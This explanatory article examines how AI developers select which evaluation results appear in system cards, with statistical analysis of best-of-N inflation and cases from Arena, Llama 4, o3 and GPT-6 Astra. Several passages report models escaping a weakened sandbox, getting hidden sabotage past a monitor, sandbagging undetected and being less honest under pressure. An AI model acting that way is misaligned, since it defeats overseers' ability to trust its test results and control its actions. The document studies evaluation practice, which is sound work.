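# Selective reporting of model evaluations in AI system cards

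## What a system card is and where choices enter it

A system card, also called a model card, is the document an AI developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually on the day it releases the model. For the most advanced systems, it is often the fullest public account of what the model can do and how it behaves, so customers, journalists and regulators rely on it. But developers test many versions of a model under many conditions, and only some of the results reach the card. If those results are not a fair sample of everything the developer found, outsiders will form a mistaken picture even when every number in the card is correct, an error statisticians call selection bias.

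Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a short document that gives a model's test results separately for different groups of people and conditions of use. Their examples were cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. The template had room for ethical considerations, but according to *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for standard evaluation reports, it had no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

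Those subjects now take up most of a card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are one model in two configurations. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. The card opens with the tests required by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. These tests assess whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and whether it could automate AI research. The next chapters cover hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts through tools, and alignment, meaning roughly whether the model behaves as its makers intend. All of this fills about 125 pages. The card then has a chapter on the model's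 possible welfare and ends with about 40 pages of general benchmarks (coding, mathematics, law, medicine).

### The terms of testing

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. An alignment evaluation tests how it tends to behave, for example whether it deceives people or exceeds its permissions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one of each for Anthropic's next release, Claude Mythos 5.2. In the capability test, Anthropic had the model look for 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them. In the alignment test, Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials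 or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which is a few months older.

A capability score measures what a model did in a given test, which may be well below what it could do. The gap depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, training or computing time. In a test of covert sabotage, Anthropic searched for the prompts with which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, most often got a hidden task past a monitor, and found a success rate of 15%. A less thorough search would presumably have produced a lower, more reassuring figure.

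A model's score also depends on the harness, which is the software and tools that give the model its task, run its commands and return the output. Another factor is reasoning effort, a setting (from "low" to "max" in Anthropic's models) that governs how much work the model puts into a problem before it finishes. More effort usually helps, but not always. On FrontierCode, a test of software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort because at higher levels it made small unrequested changes to other files, which the grading rules count as failures.

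The safeguards around a model can change its capability score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and the gap is well above the standard error of about two points.

### Five choices between training and publication

Anthropic pretrained Mythos 5.1 on a very large body of text and other data, then shaped it into an assistant through post-training. During training, it saved checkpoints, or snapshots, which are copies of the model at particular points. For testing, it also made a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Some developers also train several variants, which are candidates for release that differ in training or tuning. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively for research and engineering. Using a model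 inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, whether or not the public also has access.

The developer must first decide which models get a card. Anthropic's rule is to publish one with each model release, so a powerful model can be in use inside the company without one. The Mythos 5.1 card mentions two such models, "Model 1" and "Model 2", which Anthropic discussed in its August 2026 risk report and has no plans to release to the public. A model can also get a card without a general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that only selected organisations could use. Developers can also cover a model in an appendix to another model's card. OpenAI added an appendix on two sibling models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nearly three weeks after the card first appeared.

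Developers also choose which checkpoint to test. Anthropic uses the final snapshot by default, but it departed from this for much of its work on biological weapons. The final model tends to refuse such requests, and a refusal looks the same as inability in the scores. Anthropic therefore took several of its results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which it calls representative of the finished model. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but readers have to trust that the two snapshots have the same abilities. Anthropic also states in the summary of the risk chapter that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot, then describes using the earlier one two pages later. This looks like a drafting slip, but someone who read only the summary would be wrong about which model the experts had tested.

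Choosing tests and settings involves many small decisions, most of them defensible. On ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild 200 programs without seeing their source code, Anthropic dropped 34 tasks because the original programs did not reliably pass their own tests, and it removed the six-hour time limit. It also stopped running an older set of AI research tasks because recent models had beaten the best human scores. OpenAI retired two of its tests of prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads) for a similar reason.

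A technical change of this kind can reverse the ranking of two models. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, so that newer models could take it with their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but on the new one Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to mean anything about risk, which seems fair because all four scores are more than double the expert average of 0.221. The same shift could decide the outcome on a test where models score close to a threshold.

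Developers also choose whether to revise the model and test it again, as OpenAI describes doing for Astra. Testers inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. The company then works on the weaknesses they find and checks that the old attacks no longer succeed. This makes the model safer, but it also changes what a good score means, because the model may have learned little beyond how to pass the test. To guard against that, OpenAI took half the attacks in one set of jailbreak tests from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data. OpenAI also required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could begin to use it. This requirement protects people, but it also selects for versions that do well on those particular tests.

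Last, someone decides which results to print. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, scores on 212 benchmarks for this and other Anthropic models. The general capabilities chapter of the public card covers roughly 40. Some of the rest appear in other chapters, and many may be obsolete or near-duplicates. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid results because they were embarrassing, but readers cannot check without a list of the 212. Anthropic also withholds many of its indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own research, because it considers them sensitive.

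Published results can also change. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after publication because it had set up the evaluation wrongly, and it removed a comparison chart it thought confusing from the alignment section. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a smaller correction: Fable 5 had done best on a test called Vending-Bench at high effort, not at max effort as the first edition said. Both companies log such changes at the top of the card, so readers can at least see that it has been revised.

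None of these choices is fabrication, which means reporting a result that nobody obtained. Selection also differs from contamination, in which test questions or answers leak into a model's training data. Anthropic does not rule out contamination for one mathematics test built from papers from June 2026, the last month of the model's training data. Selection differs, too, from sandbagging, in which the model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors.

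### Two uses that reward opposite errors

A card is partly a sales document. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement for the next version, leads with what the models achieved in testing before release: results on two open problems in black hole physics, and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours. High scores help sell a model, so a developer gains by testing its best checkpoint with its best harness at the most favorable effort level.

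The same document also supports a finding that the model is safe enough to release, and for this purpose low scores on dangerous abilities help the developer. Anthropic reasons, for example, that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test in which the model must diagnose faults that the company's engineers have solved. Mythos 5.1 scores lower, which Anthropic counts as evidence that the model has not crossed the threshold for automated research. Weak prompting, a poorly designed harness or too little computing time would also lower the score. A developer could therefore avoid expensive safeguards by running a weapons test carelessly, although the same carelessness on a coding benchmark would lose it sales.

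Alignment evaluations are a simpler case because customers and people assessing the risk of a catastrophe both want a model that stays within its permissions. Developers have no commercial reason to find more bad behaviour, except perhaps the fear that users will find it first.

Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% at rediscovering vulnerabilities, which helps sell it to companies that want to secure their software but also indicates how much damage it could do if misused. Developers seem willing to publicize such results. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model yet for cyber work, and OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety framework. Developers are probably most tempted to understate a dangerous ability when few customers want it and a higher score would bring new restrictions, which is more true of biological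 weapons than of hacking.

An incentive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it, and the Mythos 5.1 card contains a good deal of evidence against that. Using the helpful-only version raises the biology scores. Anthropic suggested that the CoBench result might understate the model's ability, because staff found it somewhat more useful for such work than Opus 5, which had scored higher. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" earlier.

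The card mostly lacks a commitment, made before testing, to what result would have changed the decision. Anthropic does set numerical thresholds for some individual tests, and Mythos 5.1 passed those on two long virology tasks. But it sets no such threshold for the larger judgment of whether a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the newer model had not crossed that line, but asked what kind of higher number would have counted as crossing it. Without an answer, a developer can see the results before deciding whether they are high enough to matter.

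## How choosing among results distorts them

How much selection misleads readers depends on how many results the developer could choose from, how much those results varied by chance, and whether the developer disclosed the rest.

Every test score depends partly on luck. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and the model would have scored slightly higher or lower on another equally good set. Its answers also vary from one run to the next. The standard error measures this luck. It is roughly the typical distance between a score and the true score, which is the average the model would reach on an endless supply of similar questions. For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that truly gets 70% right therefore has a standard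 error of about 2 points on a 500-question test.

### The best of N

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, all with a true score of exactly 70%. It tests each one on its own random set of 500 questions, and the errors follow a bell curve. No variant is better than any other, but the scores scatter, mostly between 66% and 74%, and one of them comes out on top. The average value of that top score is:

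expected best score = true score + c × standard error

The number c depends only on how many candidates there are. It is about 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. With ten variants, the expected best score is 70 + 1.54 × 2.05, or about 73%. A developer who publishes only that figure is doing best-of-N reporting, and readers will overestimate the model's score by about three points.

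The effect grows slowly with N. Going from one variant to four adds about two points in this example, while going from ten to 27 adds less than one, so a developer can get most of the benefit without dozens of attempts. On a large test, even a very large search produces a modest gain. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) cites a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, from keeping the best of 10,000 random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start a training run). The size of the test matters more than N. With 50 questions instead of 500, the standard error is about 6.5 points and the expected best score among ten variants is 80%.

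Developers usually test all their variants on the same questions, which reduces the effect. If the set happens to contain many easy questions, all ten scores rise together, so the developer gains nothing from that luck by choosing the highest. Choosing inflates the result only through luck that differs between variants. With repeated runs of one model on a fixed set, that luck comes only from the answers the model happens to give.

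In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance (the square of the standard error) of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two models of similar ability, this implies a correlation of about one half between their scores. The standard error that matters for selection then falls from 2.05 points to 1.45, and the expected highest of ten scores falls from about 73% to about 72%.

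The luck that variants share still matters, because readers can't tell whether the question set happened to favor the whole family, and rerunning the test won't show them. Wang criticizes the published error bars for Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, because they count only the variation between runs. A developer can also exploit shared luck by running several benchmarks and publishing only the favorable results.

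All of this assumes that the reported standard error is accurate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A reported standard error of 2 points would then really be between 3.3 and 5 points. Some of the extra error probably comes from choices such as the prompt wording or the model that grades the answers. A developer can select on that part of the error by trying several prompts and keeping the best, but not if it holds those choices fixed across its variants.

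By the same arithmetic, reporting the lowest of several results understates a model's score, which matters for safety thresholds. Suppose a developer must add expensive safeguards if a model scores 69% or more on a weapons test, and the model's true score is 70%. On a single test of 500 random questions, the model will score below 69% about 30% of the time. If the developer runs ten such tests, each with new questions, and reports the lowest score, that score will be below 69% about 97% of the time.

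Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* how much choosing the highest result overstates the top score on 14 public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, found the winner on that sample, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for the sample's smaller size, they estimated that the top scores were overstated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest figure came from a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

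On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the top score was overstated by an estimated 0.9 points. That is small for a field of 173 models because only a few were close enough to the top to win by luck. But seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Halving the overstatement would take about four times as many tasks.

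Xu and colleagues checked their method by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark and scoring it again on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced the gap to 0.73. These figures measure only the effect of chance when choosing among models already on the leaderboard. If the developers had privately picked their best variants before submitting them, that would add further bias.

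### How much of a selected lead is real

Variants usually do differ in ability, and then the highest score reflects some of both. The share of a lead that is real depends on how widely the true scores vary compared with the noise:

real share of the lead = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

A variant's "lead" is the gap between its score and the average of all the candidates. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls an extreme score toward the average. If the two variances are equal, half of the lead is real.

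The table applies the formula to the best of ten variants. It assumes that true scores and noise both follow bell curves, and that the noise is independent with a standard error of 2 points. Spread is the standard deviation of the true scores, or their typical distance from the average. All figures are in points and rounded.

| Spread of true scores | Measured lead of the top variant | Real part | Luck |
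|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

In the third row, the developer has picked a variant that really is 2.2 points better than average, which is a good reason to release it, but the published score is still 2.2 points too high. This can happen without bad faith. A developer should release the best variant, but if it reports the score it used to choose that variant, it will overstate the performance customers get.

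In auctions, the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize, which economists call the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) extended this to decisions in general. Even when estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. The paper simulated a choice among three options, but an error made the effect look too small, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right figures. When the options are equally good, the chosen one's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. The estimate is still too high when the chooser usually picks the best option. When the options' true values lie one standard error apart, the chooser is right 73% of the time and the excess is 0.54 standard errors (the original paper had 0.22). At two standard errors apart,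 the chooser is right 92% of the time and the excess is 0.21.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured both the real gain and the inflation from selection when small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of test questions, the selection set. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out questions that played no part in the choice. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

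They found the same pattern in GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts. With 16 selection questions, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points at classifying questions, of which 19.2 points were real. At sorting bank customers' queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On grade-school mathematics, the apparent gain was 6.2 points, but the prompt was actually 0.9 points worse.

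System cards rarely rely on tests as small as 16 questions, so the size of these gaps doesn't carry over to them, but the formula mostly does. Hu and Tang checked it in nine settings, and its prediction of the real share was off by an average of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. It overestimated the share when a few rewrites scored extremely badly, because those few widened the spread of true scores without making the top candidates easier to tell apart. The same problem should arise for a developer if a few of its training runs failed completely. *SAGE* (2026) applied shrinkage to a series of prompt changes that had each won a comparison. The noise was larger than the spread of true effects, so less than half of a typical winner's lead remained after shrinkage.

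When the same test is reused over many rounds, the successors to a lucky version have to beat its inflated score, which limits further inflation. Hu and Tang found that later winners overstated their gains less than the first ones did, although the inflation that had already built up remained.

Testing the chosen variant on new questions removes the bias on average, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. In the same experiments, scoring the starting and final versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identifying the candidate that scored best on the search questions from estimating how well that candidate will do on new ones, though people often use one number for both. Customers and regulators need that estimate, and a score from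 the search doesn't provide it. Without a fresh test, readers can't correct the score unless they know how many candidates were tried and how widely their scores varied.

Choosing the highest result is easier to defend when testing for dangerous abilities. Suppose the ten candidates are ten ways of prompting the same model, and some really do draw out more of its ability. The best prompt comes closer than the average prompt to what a determined attacker could get. Luck can make the model look slightly more dangerous than it is, but overstating the danger is usually a less serious mistake than understating it.

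### Missing cases

A record can also mislead because part of it is missing. When the missing cases are failures, the usual name for this is survivorship bias, as when a database of investment funds leaves out funds that have closed. In AI, the missing cases may be models that a developer judged too risky to release.

Leaving out the riskiest models lowers the worst visible score much more than the average, and the worst score is the one that matters for catastrophic risk. Suppose twenty models have risk scores that follow a bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If the two riskiest are removed, the expected average of the remaining 18 is about 48, a change few readers would notice, but the expected worst score falls from about 69 to about 61. With a hundred models and the ten riskiest removed, the average still drops by only about 2 points, but the worst score drops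 by nearly 13.

Leaving out results can distort the average more when a few models account for most of the risk. Suppose 18 models cause one incident each and two cause 50 each. The true average is 5.9 incidents per model, but leaving out the worst two lowers it to 1.

Whether this counts as a distortion depends on the question. If a developer doesn't release its two riskiest models, the other 18 fairly represent what the public can use, but they are a poor guide to what the developer can build or what its own staff may be using. Missing models can bias beliefs about capability in either direction, because developers may withhold models that are disappointingly weak or dangerously strong.

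The same thing happens to individual results when a developer reports a change only if it appears to help. Hu and Tang work through a case with a single candidate, so there is no best-of-N effect. In terms of the earlier example, if a change makes a model 2 points worse and the comparison has a standard error of 2 points, the comparison will still show an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is about 3 points too high on average, so readers see a gain of about 1 point instead of the actual 2-point loss. If the developer drops the other 84% of results, the published record will contain nothing to correct the mistake.

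### Repeated safety tests

Safety tests often end in a pass or a fail, and a flawed model can pass by luck. Suppose a sound model passes a test 90% of the time, a flawed one passes 20% of the time, and a model is equally likely to be sound or flawed before the test. Out of 100 sound and 100 flawed models, about 90 sound ones and 20 flawed ones will pass. A model that has passed once therefore has a 20 in 110 chance of being flawed, or about 18%.

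If the developer can instead try up to five times, with independent luck each time, and stops at the first pass, practically all the sound models pass. A flawed model fails all five attempts 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), so 67 of the 100 flawed ones also pass. A reader who knows only that the model eventually passed should put the chance of a flaw at 67 in 167, or about 40%. With ten tries allowed, the chance is about 47%, and with more it approaches 50%, which is what the reader believed before any testing.

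A card that reports the full sequence of results is far more informative than one that reports only the final pass, because readers can see whether the model failed earlier attempts. If the model passed on its first attempt, the chance of a flaw is still 18%, however many more attempts the developer would have allowed. If it failed four times and then passed, the chance is 99.9%.

Repeated tries are rarely independent, however, because a flawed model that fails a set of scenarios once will probably fail the same scenarios again. If the reruns always agreed, five attempts would be no more lenient than one, and the figure would stay at 18%. For most retests of an unchanged model, the figure is probably between 18% and 40%.

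Developers also change the model between attempts, which can make a late pass much stronger or much weaker evidence. Suppose the developer retrains the model after each failure, and this removes the flaw half of the time. After up to five attempts, a model that has passed has about a 17% chance of being flawed, slightly less than after a single pass with no repairs, so genuine repairs can fully offset the extra chances to pass.

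Suppose instead that the retraining only teaches the model to do better on the test, without fixing the flaw, and that a flawed model's chance of passing rises from 20% to 60% after the first failure. Then 98% of flawed models pass within five attempts, and the chance of a flaw after a pass is 49%, almost the same as before the test. In both cases, an outsider sees a failure, some retraining and a pass. A test the developer didn't train against, like part of OpenAI's jailbreak testing for Astra, can help to tell the two cases apart.

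### The direction of each error

The table below shows how each choice shifts what outsiders believe. "Too low" under risk means that the model or the developer looks safer than it is. The names in quotation marks come from Leech and colleagues, who catalogued 44 questionable practices and judged whether each could plausibly happen by accident. Of the five named here, they judged that only prompt hacking could. That seems too strict for the file drawer, since a team can leave out an obsolete benchmark without considering the model's score on it.

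| Choice | Error about capability | Error about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the highest score from several variants, runs or seeds ("golden seed") | Too high | Too high if the test measures a dangerous ability |
| Choosing the best prompt or harness after seeing the scores ("prompt hacking", "harness hacking") | Too high for ordinary use, and unfair to rivals tested with less care | Closer to the truth for dangerous abilities, or slightly too high |
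| Publishing the lowest score on a dangerous ability, or testing it with little effort | Too low | Too low |
| Publishing the best of several alignment results | Little effect | Too low |
| Leaving out unfavorable results ("file drawer") | Too high if the model did badly on ordinary tasks | Too low if the results showed dangerous abilities or bad behavior |
| Testing one checkpoint and releasing another | Either way | Either way; too low if the released model is more able or less restrained |
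| Retesting an unchanged model until it passes | Little effect | Too low |
| Training away only the specific failures that testers found ("whack-a-mole") | Little effect | Too low, unless the repair also works on new cases |
| Leaving out the strongest or riskiest unreleased models | Too low for what the developer can build | Too low, especially for the worst case |
| Leaving out weak or failed models | Too high for the developer's typical model | Either way, depending on why they failed |

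## Reporting the best-scoring variant or test setting

The most fully documented case of best-of-N reporting comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. In each contest, which the site calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site opened in 2023 and soon became the standard public ranking of chatbots, with considerable influence on the press and the industry.

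Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that sports and online games also use to rank players. It assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Excluding ties, a model should win 64% of its battles against one that scores 100 points lower and 57% against one that scores 50 points lower.

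### Private tests before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues assembled records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Those records appeared to leave out private tests, so the team also sampled the site directly from January to March 2025. In 5,864 battles, their program prompted the anonymous models for their names and developers. The answers pointed to 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. The team found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic labs.

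A model's answer about who built it can be wrong. Several systems built by Arena's own researchers answered that they came from OpenAI or Google, and another company's model built on Llama could have been mistaken for one of Meta's. The count could also be too low, because the team failed to identify 14 of the anonymous models and didn't look at Arena's coding leaderboards. The figure of 27 is therefore an estimate, though probably a good one. In its published reply, Arena disputes much of the paper but not this count.

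Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they started looking into the site after one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles.

### What a developer gains by choosing

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They then compared two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

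Arena replied, correctly, that the error bars of the two identical copies overlap, so the scores give no evidence of a difference in ability. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that kind of luck. The gap of 38 points between the two different variants is harder to explain by chance. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so one variant probably was better at pleasing Arena's voters.

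To estimate what a larger search would gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants have an average score of 1200. The preprint reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in a summary of the findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. The abstract of the conference version gives no figure for the simulation.

The two results can't come from the same assumptions. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a 100-point gain from ten variants implies one of about 65. The lower result is probably the intended one, since it also appears in the appendix. Arena objected to a claim of "100+ points" in its reply, so the higher result may be left over from an earlier draft.

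Even the lower figure depends on how much the variants differ, and Arena complained that the team had chosen that amount arbitrarily. The complaint has some merit, because the preprint's only measurement of how widely a real developer's candidates vary comes from two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which are too few to estimate a spread.

### Whether fresh votes remove the bias

Arena's main defence is that any gain from luck in the early votes shrinks to zero as people keep voting after a model's release. Arena estimates this gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

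Singh and colleagues agree that the bias eventually disappears when the variants are identical. With 3,000 votes for each variant, they estimate a standard error of 6.3 points and a gain of about 18 points from choosing the best of 50. Their approximate formula overestimates the gain for a search of this size, and the exact calculation gives about 14 points. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck therefore differ by only a few points. Both are small, since a model with a 14-point lead should win 52% of its battles.

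How quickly the bias shrinks depends on what Arena does with the pre-release votes. If Arena discarded them at release, the bias would disappear immediately. If it pools them with the new votes, a 14-point gain falls to 7 points after another 3,000 votes and to about 1 point after another 30,000. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. With pooled votes, more than 8 of the 14 points would remain when Arena removed the mark.

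When variants differ in ability, part of the gain from publishing the best one is real. Singh and colleagues treat the whole gain as a bias that remains however many people vote. But if each variant in their simulation, where the gain was 50 points, had 3,000 votes, only about 3 of those points would be luck. The other 47 would be a real difference between the published variant and the developer's average candidate. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is a good thing, and a customer who gets that same model has little to complain about, because it would score about the same if tested again.

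Selecting the best of many variants makes comparisons between developers unfair. A company that tests 20 variants can rank above a rival that submitted only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. Readers who use the ranking to judge which company builds better models will then draw the wrong conclusion, and new votes will support the same ranking.

It is disputed whether every developer had the same chance to test several variants and report the best. Singh and colleagues concluded that Arena had told only a few favored companies about private testing. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow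 everyone to test multiple variants, so smaller developers may well not have known that they could.

Fresh votes also can't be used to detect whether a developer has tuned its model to the tastes of the site's visitors, because they come from the same kind of visitors typing the same kind of prompts. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the site. As the Arena share of the training data increased from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed.

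Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the live site. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the effect but less reason to doubt that it exists, since the paper cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and the live site's. Private testing makes this kind of tuning easier, because a developer can collect the prompts that visitors send to each of its variants.

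### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, still allows most of what Singh and colleagues criticized. Developers can test several variants under anonymous labels, see the scores in private and withdraw any variant before it has a stable rating. Arena now states openly that this is available to everyone. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing at, for example, three variants at a time, but the policy includes neither rule.

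Arena did tighten other rules. When a developer releases a model that it has tested privately, Arena treats the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, no matter how many variants the developer tried. The policy doesn't say how many votes are enough. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, even if the early results look bad.

The policy also requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, but only for models listed before their public release. Arena normally lists only models that the public can already use. A developer can get a listing up to two weeks early if it makes the model available on Arena, publicly commits to a release date within that window, and gives this written confirmation. If the two models turn out to differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test it again.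 For a model that goes through private testing and then an ordinary release, the safeguard is the fresh votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick and o3

The identity rule is meant to prevent cases like Meta's Llama 4 entry in April 2025, which appeared on the leaderboard as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Arena's statement that this was a customized model, optimized for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 battle results for public inspection and added the publicly downloadable version of Maverick to the leaderboard.

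More votes would have made the original score more precise but would not have corrected it, because the tested model differed from the one people could download. That difference matters much more than the luck of choosing among 27 variants.

Meta denied reports that it had inflated its results by using an internal version of the model. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them. Tuning a special version for voters is a deliberate act, and LeCun was senior enough that his admission carries weight, although "fudged" doesn't specify who decided what. The label "Experimental" was a partial disclosure, but readers couldn't tell from it that the score belonged to a different model. The evidence of intent is stronger here than in the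 two OpenAI cases that follow.

OpenAI announced scores for o3 in December 2024 and released a model of that name in April 2025, but the December scores came from a different system that used more computing power. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, published a new analysis of o3 on April 22, 2025.

Because both the model and the resources had changed, customers couldn't use the December scores to predict how the product would perform, or work out how much of any shortfall came from each change. The December scores were more informative, though, for readers who wanted to know what OpenAI could build. Announcing results before a product exists isn't deceptive in itself, but it becomes misleading if people still associate the early scores with the product after its release. The sequence of events doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted that to happen.

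### GPT-6 Astra and the "maximum at any effort"

A developer can also choose among test settings for a single model. A note below the tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of September 3, 2026, describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort". This means that for each test, OpenAI reported the model's highest score at any reasoning level.

Customers can choose the same effort level, so this is less serious than publishing the score of a model they can't get. But many will use a cheaper setting and get worse results than the table suggests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Astra 57 points on its general index at max effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low.

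ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. It scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize foundation published results for every effort level under two harnesses, so readers can see what OpenAI was choosing from.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
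| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's post reports 99.9%, the best of the twelve results. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch reported 98.6%, which matches the result at max effort, so OpenAI appears to have switched to a different effort level for the post. The change added 1.3 points, though some of that is probably luck because the scores in that column are so close together.

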